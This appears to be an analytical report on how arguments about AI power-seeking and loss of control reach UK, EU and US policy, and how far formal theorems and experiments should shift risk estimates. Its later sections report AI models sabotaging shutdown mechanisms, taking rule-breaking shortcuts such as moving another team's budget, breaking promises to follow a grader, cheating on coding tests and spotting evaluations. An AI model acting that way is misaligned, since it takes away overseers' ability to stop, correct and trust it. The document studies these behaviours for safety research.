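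The press left out different parts of the testimony. The Independent kept "it could kill everyone" and the treat cupboard analogy, and reported that the researchers had advised regulating AI like nuclear weapons. At the hearing, Osborne had said that if everyone came to see advanced AI as comparably dangerous, "perhaps we could arrive at similar frameworks". Cohen had wanted to restrict only some algorithms and leave many valuable kinds of AI alone.

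The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) was the inquiry's last report. The announcement, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, endorses the UK's sectoral approach, in which existing regulators deal with AI in their own industries. This approach is closer to Osborne's advice to judge applications case by case than to Cohen's proposal to cover a dangerous type of agent in any industry.

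The Committee's September 2026 letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, began its list of concerns with reports that several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test in July. The Committee could now use an incident, rather than a story about a dog, to explain why someone might worry about control, but the incident doesn't confirm the paper's account of why an agent would seek control.

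### From the hearing to a regulatory proposal

Cohen developed his suggestion about long-term planning agents in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a policy article in *Science*. He and his co-authors, who included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose that developers report such agents to the authorities and that governments control their production to prevent anyone from building them unlawfully.

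The article's abstract bases the concern on the incentive to deceive people that such systems would have. It cites no theorem or experiment and uses no analogy. The 2022 paper offers one argument that such an incentive exists. The notes to an interview with Cohen on the AI policy podcast aipolicypod link to the paper alongside a discussion of his policy proposals. A government that relied on the paper's argument to justify production controls would need to know the argument's assumptions, because they determine which agents have the incentive.

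Others have already shifted the article's emphasis. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) groups it with work on loss of control "due to dangerous capabilities". Someone who knew the article only from this grouping might think it was about what AI systems can do, and miss its claim about incentives, which are reasons to use a capability such as planning in a particular way.

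### Evidence to Parliament in 2025 and 2026

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, on 17 December 2025 that AI companies were developing technology "that they have no way of controlling" (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). The quoted words are not testimony that controlling superintelligence is provably impossible, though a document might cite them that way.

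Yampolskiy did not claim that. He supported his position by saying that no company had published a peer-reviewed paper, a patent or even a rigorous blog post explaining how it would control superintelligence. Even if that is true, a solution could still exist. A proof of impossibility would have to define control, specify a class of systems and show that no method works for any of them. Yampolskiy left open the possibility of control when he recommended a ban, saying that research could restart if people later found that they could control superintelligence indefinitely.

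He also appealed to experiments, saying that tests had shown existing systems lying, trying to escape and resorting to blackmail, but he did not name the tests. For future systems he used an analogy, comparing the gap between a superintelligence and the smartest people to the gap between humans and squirrels.

Two numbers from the session are easy to misuse. Yampolskiy said that prediction markets expected human-level AI between 2027 and 2030, discussed its economic effects, and then gave "that" a 90 per cent chance of happening within the timeframe. It is not clear how much "that" covers, but he was not giving the probability of extinction. The MP Sir Desmond Swayne also asked how worried the witnesses were about superintelligence on a scale of one to ten. Yampolskiy said eleven, while Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania, settled on five. Yampolskiy later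 remarked that their average was about eight, but the average of two witnesses is almost no evidence of what experts in general think.

The following month, the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from Iulian Serban, who works for LawZero, a non-profit organisation that Bengio founded to build safer AI. (The transcript's cover gives the year as 2025, but its question numbers follow on from December's.) Serban told members that "we have seen" worrying behaviour from current systems, including deception, scheming and "power-seeking behaviour". He was reporting observations, so a writer should look for the experiments behind them rather than cite a power-seeking theorem, which cannot show how a language model has behaved.

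Serban also said that LawZero's planned system would be safe "from a design that has certain guarantees". Such a guarantee needs the same checks as a proof of danger, starting with what it guarantees and under which assumptions.

In January 2026 the House of Lords debated whether advanced AI would remain controllable. The question for debate, quoted in the House of Lords Library's briefing, relied on a warning from the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, about "potential future risks" from autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". This is an appeal to authority, which can be reasonable when the authority has relevant information. But MI5's warning and the 2022 paper are independent support only if MI5 did not rely on the same research. According to Westminster Brief, one speaker in the debate argued that advanced AI becomes unsafe when people develop it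 "without accountability". That argument attributes the danger to developers rather than to the agent's incentives, which are the basis of Cohen's argument.

| Evidence | Theorem cited? | Experiment cited? | Analogy or other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, 2023 hearing | No | No | Dog, bear, chess and the button on Mars |
| Osborne, 2023 hearing | No | No | The Paris dog, the dodo and nuclear weapons |
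| Cohen and colleagues, 2024 abstract | No | No | An argument about incentives |
| Yampolskiy, December 2025 | No | Refers to tests without naming any | Squirrels, weapons of mass destruction and prediction markets |
| Serban, January 2026 | No | Refers to observed behaviour without naming a study | A good scientist, and an engineer building a bridge |
| Lords question, January 2026 | No | No | A warning from the head of MI5 |

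### "Power-seeking" in the EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies to the most advanced models. The term "power-seeking" appears twice in the appendices. It first appears, in quotation marks, in a list of "propensities" that could be sources of risk, next to "harmful resistance to goal modification". The entry on loss of control, which covers the risk that people can no longer dependably steer, change or switch off a model, also lists power-seeking behaviour as one of several possible sources of that risk.

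The glossary defines neither power nor power-seeking. In the appendix, propensities include a model's "inclinations or tendencies", which gives "tendency" a different meaning from the one in the theorems. When Turner and colleagues write that optimal policies tend to seek power, they are counting reward functions, whereas the code is about how one particular model behaves. A developer could therefore find that its model does or doesn't have such a tendency, whether or not it accepts the theorem.

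The code requires developers who sign it to assess whether their models create a risk of loss of control, and to reduce that risk if it is unacceptable. A reasonable suspicion is enough to justify the assessment, so the requirement doesn't depend on the theorem being true of real systems. The code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientific data cannot yet fully assess.

A theorem could still have a small role in that assessment. The code provides for "model-independent information", which includes research not tied to a specific model. A power-seeking theorem would fit this category and give a reason to test for shutdown avoidance, but it couldn't replace the tests. Under the code, those tests should be valid outside the laboratory as well as within it.

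The code reflects Cohen's vocabulary more than his proposal. It lists "long-horizon planning" among fourteen capabilities that developers should consider, but doesn't prohibit it. It also relies heavily on the kind of testing that he told MPs would not help much against catastrophe. Its drafters anticipated part of this objection by requiring developers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators.

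Bengio co-wrote the 2024 article and chaired one of the working groups that drafted this chapter of the code. That makes influence plausible, but it is not evidence that the article, let alone the 2022 paper, shaped any particular phrase.

### Loss of control in American legislation

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers loss of control without mentioning power-seeking. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

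Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. These include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", but the law does not define loss of control. From 2027, a state department will review three of the law's definitions every year, but these only determine which models and companies count as frontier ones.

Under the law's wording, a model copying itself to an outside server would not be a reportable loss of control if nobody was hurt. It could still be reportable if the model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, though the same deception would not count in a test designed to provoke it. The law therefore mainly covers events and their consequences rather than what agents would have reason to do, which is the subject of the theorems.

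The legislature's stated reasons are similarly modest. It finds that "there is concern" that advanced AI could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and it cites a state report on frontier AI policy and testimony from its own hearings. According to the California State Senate release, the bill draws on that report's recommendations. Nothing in these findings leads back to the 2022 paper, so a writer shouldn't describe SB 53 as a law based on mathematical results about AI.

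A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control very broadly. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research, quote its list, which includes an AI system that acts contrary to its instructions, goes beyond its intended scope or subverts shutdown mechanisms. Read literally, the first item would cover a chatbot that wrote 300 words when asked for 200.

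| Text | What counts as loss of control | Must someone be harmed? | Is power-seeking mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No | Yes, as a possible source |
| SB 53 | Undefined | Yes, for an incident to be reportable as loss of control | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any of a list of behaviours, from ignoring instructions to subverting shutdown | Apparently only for the last item, unpredictable behaviour | No, though the list includes pursuing unintended goals |

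Stix and colleagues warn that without an agreed definition of loss of control, people may raise the alarm over minor events and miss the early signs of serious ones. They also argue that an ordinary malfunction could cause society to lose control of an AI system even if researchers had solved the alignment problem. If so, lawmakers have a reason to prepare for loss of control whether or not the power-seeking theorems apply to real systems.

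### Should testimony meet a paper's standard?

No one can reasonably expect a witness to recite a paper. Cohen and Osborne faced 54 questions in one session, ranging from police databases to self-driving cars. The session overran, and Osborne's video link froze partway through. One MP asked for a definition of the Turing test. Listing six technical assumptions would have taken time and probably persuaded nobody, while the treat cupboard analogy gave MPs a fairly accurate picture of the problem in under a minute. MPs were also free to ask what the argument assumed.

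MPs can't ask about a condition of a formal result if they don't know it exists, and the witness may be the only person in the room who knows where the argument is weakest. Legislators also have less chance than academic readers to discover that a claim is too strong, even though they have more power to act on it. SB 53 shows that a legislature may cite testimony as a reason for a law.

A fair standard is that testimony can leave out detail but should not make a result sound stronger than it is. Witnesses should say what kind of support they have, mention the condition most likely to fail and put the rest in writing. By this standard, Cohen did well when he limited his warning to long-term planning agents and much less well when he answered the question about CERN. He could have said:

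"A peer-reviewed paper I co-wrote argues that this kind of agent would probably try to take control of its rewards. It relies on six assumptions, which we can send you. I think there's a fair chance that some of them would fail."

That takes about 20 seconds to say. MPs learn from it that the claim comes from one paper, that the witness wrote the paper and that he has doubts about parts of it.

People who use testimony afterwards have less excuse for mistakes, because they have time to check it. Committee staff can ask a witness for the paper behind a striking claim and cite it next to the quotation. A risk document should cite the transcript only to show what the witness said, and should cite the paper, with its assumptions, to show whether the argument works.

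## Deciding how much a theorem should change an estimate

A reader who knows what a theorem proves and which premise it supports still has to decide how much it should change the estimate. Experimental results are informative because they could have turned out differently, which isn't true of a proof. For example, Turner and colleagues' theorem about avoiding shutdown would be just as provable if every AI system switched itself off on request.

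### Why a proof can be evidence at all

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If the evidence is only that a theorem is true, the ratio is exactly 1 and the estimate should not change, because the theorem is true whatever AI systems do. Someone who already knew every consequence of a set of definitions would learn nothing from a proof about them.

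Real readers can't see everything their assumptions imply, so a proof can teach them something. If they only half trusted an informal argument, the proof shows that it contains no logical mistake. They may also learn which conditions the argument needs, which can lower an estimate as well as raise it. Someone who thought that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on might be surprised that Krakovna and Kramar's result can reverse when every reward is negative.

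Even when a theorem's logic is sound, no proof can establish whether its conditions hold for the systems in the forecast.

Economists have long faced the same problem. In *Credible Worlds* (2000), Robert Sugden asked how we can learn about real cities from Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of counter move around a board. The rules allow a counter to stay put when it is in a local minority, but the board still ends up sharply divided. Sugden argued that the model is an imaginary city rather than a simplified copy of a real one, and that we reason from it to real cities much as we reason from one real city to another. The inference is only as strong as our belief that the imaginary city could exist, given what we know about how people behave.

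By this standard, the power-seeking models are only partly credible. They plausibly assume an agent that compares its options and picks the one that best serves its goal, since chess programs already do something similar. But a forecast based on the counts also requires a training process that spreads goals evenly over everything an agent could value, which is harder to believe.

### When several theorems agree

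Modellers often test a result by changing the assumptions and checking whether it still holds, a method called robustness analysis. The biologist Richard Levins summarised it in 1966 as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If several models are each wrong in a different way and all lead to the same result, the errors probably didn't produce it. This reasoning requires the models to be independent, and in 1993 Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that models may agree only because of something they have in common.

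Turner and colleagues, Turner and Tadepalli, and Krakovna and Kramar all shuffle values among outcomes and count the results, so their agreement doesn't test that method. It does show that the result doesn't depend on perfect optimisation.

Tarsney varies more of the assumptions. He points out that the earlier theorems assume either rewards that add up over time or a particular kind of environment, such as a universe divided into regions. He replaces these with decision trees in which the agent cares only about the final outcome, and a limited form of the convergence claim still holds. But he also assumes that a random agent is exactly as likely to have any given set of values as to have those values shuffled among the outcomes. He defends this as a way to represent ignorance about an agent's goals, which is reasonable if we are ignorant of them. If we know something about how the agent was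 trained, his paper has the same weakness as the other three.

Suppose we assign one theorem a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which would raise a 50 per cent estimate to about 55 per cent. Three independent theorems of the same strength would have a combined ratio of 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.7, which would raise the 50 per cent estimate to about 63 per cent. If all three depend on the same doubtful assumption, the second and third add very little, and the estimate should stay close to 55 per cent.

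### From a likelihood ratio to a probability

A reader applies a likelihood ratio by converting the probability to odds, multiplying by the ratio and converting back. A probability of 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1. A ratio of 1.2 gives odds of 1.2 to 1, or about 55 per cent (1.2/2.2). A ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. The same ratio moves an estimate less when the reader is already fairly sure either way.

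| Probability before | After a ratio of 1.2 | After a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 25% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% |

Both ratios are illustrations, since nobody has measured the likelihood ratio of a power-seeking theorem. A reader can still work out what they would have to believe to justify each one. Take the claim that a certain AI agent, in a situation unlike any in its training, will avoid being shut down. Let p be the reader's probability before learning of Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, f the chance that the theorem's conditions roughly hold for this agent, and q the probability the reader would give the claim if they did. If the conditions fail, the theorem is irrelevant and the reader stays at p. Then:

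new probability = f × q + (1 − f) × p

If the agent could settle in 19 places other than shutdown, the theorem's minimum is 19/20, so let q, the probability if the theorem's conditions hold, be 95 per cent. Let p, the probability if they don't, be 50 per cent. If the reader gives the conditions a one in ten chance of holding, the new probability is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 54.5 per cent, which is odds of about 1.2 to 1. To reach 75 per cent, the reader has to give the conditions a chance of about 56 per cent.

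The lower figure seems reasonable for a forecast about today's language-model agents. Their goals may come partly from their instructions, they don't optimise perfectly, and what they learned about obeying people may carry over to new situations. The higher figure would need specific evidence that the agent has a stable goal, plans well, could continue in many different ways if it isn't shut down, and had nothing in its training that made it more likely to value shutdown than any other unfamiliar outcome. An agent that learned by trial and error in a simulated world where no one ever switched it off might qualify.

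The formula also assumes that the reader hadn't already taken the informal argument into account when arriving at 50 per cent. If they had, the ratio should be closer to 1.

### Moving the premises in Carlsmith's estimate

The probabilities Carlsmith assigns to his six premises multiply to 5.1 per cent. The theorems could affect only the third premise, that it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power than systems that would, and the fourth, that some deployed systems do seek power and cause great damage. The table changes only these two probabilities.

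| Change | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 65% | 5.1% |
| Lower premise 4 | 40% | 50% | 4.0% |
| Raise premise 4 | 40% | 80% | 6.3% |
| Raise both because of the same theorem | 50% | 80% | 7.9% |
| Apply a ratio of 1.2 to premise 3 only | 44% | 65% | 5.7% |
| Apply a ratio of 3 to premise 3 only | 67% | 65% | 8.6% |

Counting the theorem twice raises the total by 2.8 percentage points instead of 1.2, to 7.9 per cent. Two adjustments that each look modest therefore have the same effect as leaving premise 3 at 40 per cent and treating premise 4 as certain, which would mean having no doubt that deployed systems will seek power and cause a trillion dollars of damage.

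Raising the probability of premise 4 from 65 to 80 per cent requires a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, which is high for theorems that don't cover damage. Lowering it to 50 per cent requires a ratio of about 0.5. To justify that reduction, a sceptic needs positive evidence that systems will not behave this way, because rejecting the theorems is not enough.

Applying a single ratio to premise 3, as some of the rows do, is the most defensible use of a theorem here. A ratio of 1.2 raises the total by about half a percentage point, far less than the swings in Carlsmith's own estimate. At a ratio of 3, the theorem would matter, and the argument should then be about whether its conditions hold.

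### Shutdown tests and unclear instructions

Since 2025, researchers have been able to test some of these conditions on language models. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown.

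Other researchers then ran a similar test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to ask for the problem that would shut it down.

| Advance instruction about shutdown | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |

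With the clearest wording, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. Telling them that a newer model would replace them made no difference. Palisade also tried clearer instructions and still found some resistance, but its wording worked less well in the other team's test too, so phrasing explains part of the disagreement.

The simplest explanation is that the models had two conflicting instructions and it was unclear which took priority. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) say that the follow-up work can explain much of the resistance this way. On this view, the test gives little evidence of a drive to survive.

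Critics reply that a model that blocks its own shutdown to finish a task is doing what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, even without such a drive. In their view, its obedience to a clearer instruction shows only that it currently prioritizes following instructions over finishing the task. They add that developers can't list every harmful shortcut in a prompt.

Much of this dispute is about where a model's goal comes from. If a model takes its goal from each new set of instructions, developers can add a line that puts shutdown first, and better models should understand that line more reliably. If the goal comes from training, the line may have no effect on it. The critics doubt that this distinction offers much safety, since a model that concludes in every session that staying on is useful would behave much like one that kept a goal from training.

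Krakovna and Kramar's theorem assumes that the agent learned its goal in training and keeps it in the new situation. This assumption fits the Gemini test poorly, because one sentence in the prompt changed the behaviour almost completely. The result should lower f for similar agents under similar instructions. It matters less for an agent that pursues one objective for months.

A model's attachment to its own survival is also hard to separate from an honest opinion about which system is better. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that presents benchmark scores for a deployed model and a possible replacement, then asks the same model to decide between them twice, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. A neutral version asks it to judge as an outsider. If the answer changes with the role while the scores stay the same, the scores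 can't explain the change.

### Do models take a shortcut because it is useful?

The agents in the theorems always do what best serves their goal. *Instrumental Choices* tests how far this is true of language-model agents doing office-like work on a computer. Each of its seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut that usually breaks a rule. In one, a team's cloud budget is about to run out. The agent can reduce the team's services and ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

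Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran ten models through eight versions of each task, three times each, for 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The match with Carlsmith's 5.1 per cent is a coincidence. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accounted for none.

The comparisons between versions are more informative than the total:

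- Blocking the official route raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37, an increase of 15.7 percentage points.
- When the rules permitted the shortcut, making it useless for the task lowered the rate by 7.6 points, from about 8 per cent to almost zero.
- Telling the model that success was critical made no difference.

The models therefore respond to whether a shortcut is useful, which gives some support to the inference from "this would help" to "the agent will do it". But when the official route was blocked, they took the shortcut in fewer than one run in five, whereas a perfect maximiser that cared only about finishing would have taken it nearly every time. In the blocked budget task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

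This is evidence that these agents are not optimal, unless obeying the rules is part of what they are optimising. In that case the theorem could still apply, but the writer has to count goals that include obeying rules, and many of those might favour accepting shutdown. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of strategic planning against users. They also caution that the tasks are short and that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a model's motives.

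### Does more training make it worse?

Turner and Tadepalli expected more capable training methods to produce more power-seeking. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested a similar prediction in OLMo-3, whose developers released versions from many stages of its training. They gave 76 prompts to 16 of these versions. The prompts invite behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-copying or hiding actions, and another AI model judged whether each answer showed it.

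The rate was 25.0 per cent after the model had learned from example answers and 38.2 per cent after training on preferences between answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, the rate peaked early at 46.1 per cent and then fell to 11.8 per cent in the finished model. Compared with the copy trained only on example answers, the finished model no longer showed the behaviour on 13 prompts but newly showed it on 3. A larger version of the model also had a lower rate at the end than at the start, 22.4 per cent against 35.5.

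This behaviour peaked during training and had fallen by the end, which does not support the expectation that more training brings more of it. However, solving maths and coding problems gives a model little reason to gather resources or resist oversight, as Alparslan and colleagues point out, so a different kind of training could have a different effect. The height of the peak is also uncertain, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of the answers from that stage, compared with 88 per cent of those from the finished model.

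The study is relevant to the assumption that every goal compatible with training is equally likely. If training can move the rate from 46 to 12 per cent within one stage, a model's dispositions depend heavily on the details of that training, which a count of possible goals leaves out. The prompts test what a model writes in reply, so the results are weaker evidence about what it would do with real tools.

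### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever its grader rewards can behave identically during training, so both goals fit the training. This is a real case of the ambiguity in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, and it is close to the ambiguity in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's example of the camera and the smile.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which claimed that the grader preferred one thing and OpenAI's leadership the opposite. They trained another copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. The documents never described how an AI system behaved, so the models had no example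 to copy. If the copies then behave differently, and each follows what it believes the grader wants, the original model was sensitive to the grader.

The team used several stages of an o3 training run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, which it needs to finish its work.

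| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The team found a similar pattern in a test about falsifying records. They also instilled beliefs about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. The late model followed the grader more than the early one, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Little changed when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

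Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but it often failed for the model trained to please users. They also tried it on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught it to cheat on coding tests. In one test, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it.

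The ratio of 87 to 9, almost 10, should not be used as a likelihood ratio, because both numbers describe the same late model under different beliefs. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. To get one, a writer would have to estimate how often a gap this large would appear in a model that was not seeking reward, perhaps because the documents had changed it in some unintended way.

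The experiment is evidence against the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely, and the departure is worrying because training appears to have moved this model towards the grader. The result also makes Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's third assumption, that the agent has no strong bias against valuing the signal itself, more plausible for models trained this way. It doesn't test their claims that an agent could seize the signal and defeat anyone who tried to take it back.

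The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The team needed many attempts to make the method work. They warn that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

### The October 2026 evidence review

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. For each study, three of the reviewers independently judged whether it measured the right thing, covered the whole property, and had results that would hold outside the experiment.

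They rated six properties "weakly plausible": agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation and strategic deception. They rated autonomous replication "speculative" because two studies had conflicting results. They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". No study scored well on whether its results would hold in real use. With stricter scoring, six of the eight properties would have been rated "speculative".

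"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence. It is not a probability, so it can't go directly into a product of probabilities like Carlsmith's. The review also covers only models released up to mid-2025, which leaves out every experiment from 2026, including the one on o3's grader.

Two of its ratings bear on scope conditions. The self-preservation rating, which concerns shutdown avoidance, depends on two studies that put models in artificial crises, often with strong hints about what was at stake. The rating for goal misgeneralisation depends on a single study, and the reviewers doubted whether it had measured goal misgeneralisation at all. The condition that matters most in Krakovna and Kramar's forecast, about which goals a system learns, therefore had the weakest evidence.

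Uuk and colleagues state that weak findings in current systems do not disconfirm the theoretical arguments, because the behaviour may appear only in more capable systems. This is a fair warning against complacency, but weak findings can still be some evidence against the theory. Suppose a reader gives a theory a 50 per cent chance of being right, expects a test to find shutdown resistance half the time, and would move to 60 per cent if it did. That reader must move to 40 per cent if the test finds none, because otherwise the reader would be expecting the test to raise the estimate on average. If the test is weak, the change should be small in either direction.

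In a footnote, the review also makes the common mistake of stating a theorem by Turner and colleagues without its condition on the environment. The footnote says they proved that most reward functions make it optimal for reinforcement learning agents to seek power by keeping options available. Without the condition, that statement is false, as a counterexample in their 2021 paper shows.

### What the theorems are still good for

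Some researchers think the theorems remain useful because they help identify what to investigate. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues write that formal work on power-seeking gives a theoretical basis for treating their question as well defined. Theory can also cover systems that nobody has built. Tarsney's results are most predictive for an agent close to absolute power, which no laboratory can responsibly create to study. Uuk and colleagues similarly note that realistic tests for the most dangerous properties may be impossible under responsible research practices.

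Tests on existing models may also become harder to trust. In the latest International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A proof doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on how a model behaves when it suspects a test.

The opposing view is that the theorems add little once researchers can measure behaviour. GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs of *Instrumental Choices*. If those runs were independent and representative, its true rate on such tasks would probably be below about 2 per cent, and counting reward functions could not improve that estimate. The theorems were hardly needed to choose the tests either, since a researcher who had read only Omohundro's chess robot story would have known to test for shutdown resistance.

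The second view is more convincing for forecasts about present systems in familiar kinds of work. For these forecasts, the ratio for a theorem should be very close to 1 once the measurements are available. For much more capable systems, the measurements are less relevant, and the theorem should still have some effect on the estimate. But its conditions are also harder to check, so the lack of experiments doesn't justify a higher ratio.

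Researchers could learn more about that weight by testing a prediction that follows from the theorem but not from the informal argument. According to Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, the minimum share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown rises from 1/2 to 3/4 to 9/10 as the number of other places to settle rises from one to three to nine. Negative rewards can reverse the result. None of these experiments varied the number of places or the sign of the rewards. A team could train many small agents with different goals, place them in unfamiliar environments with more or fewer ways to carry on, and count how many shut down. If the counts followed the formula, that would be a reason to raise f for agents of that kind. If they depended mainly on what the agents had learned about shutdown, f should fall.
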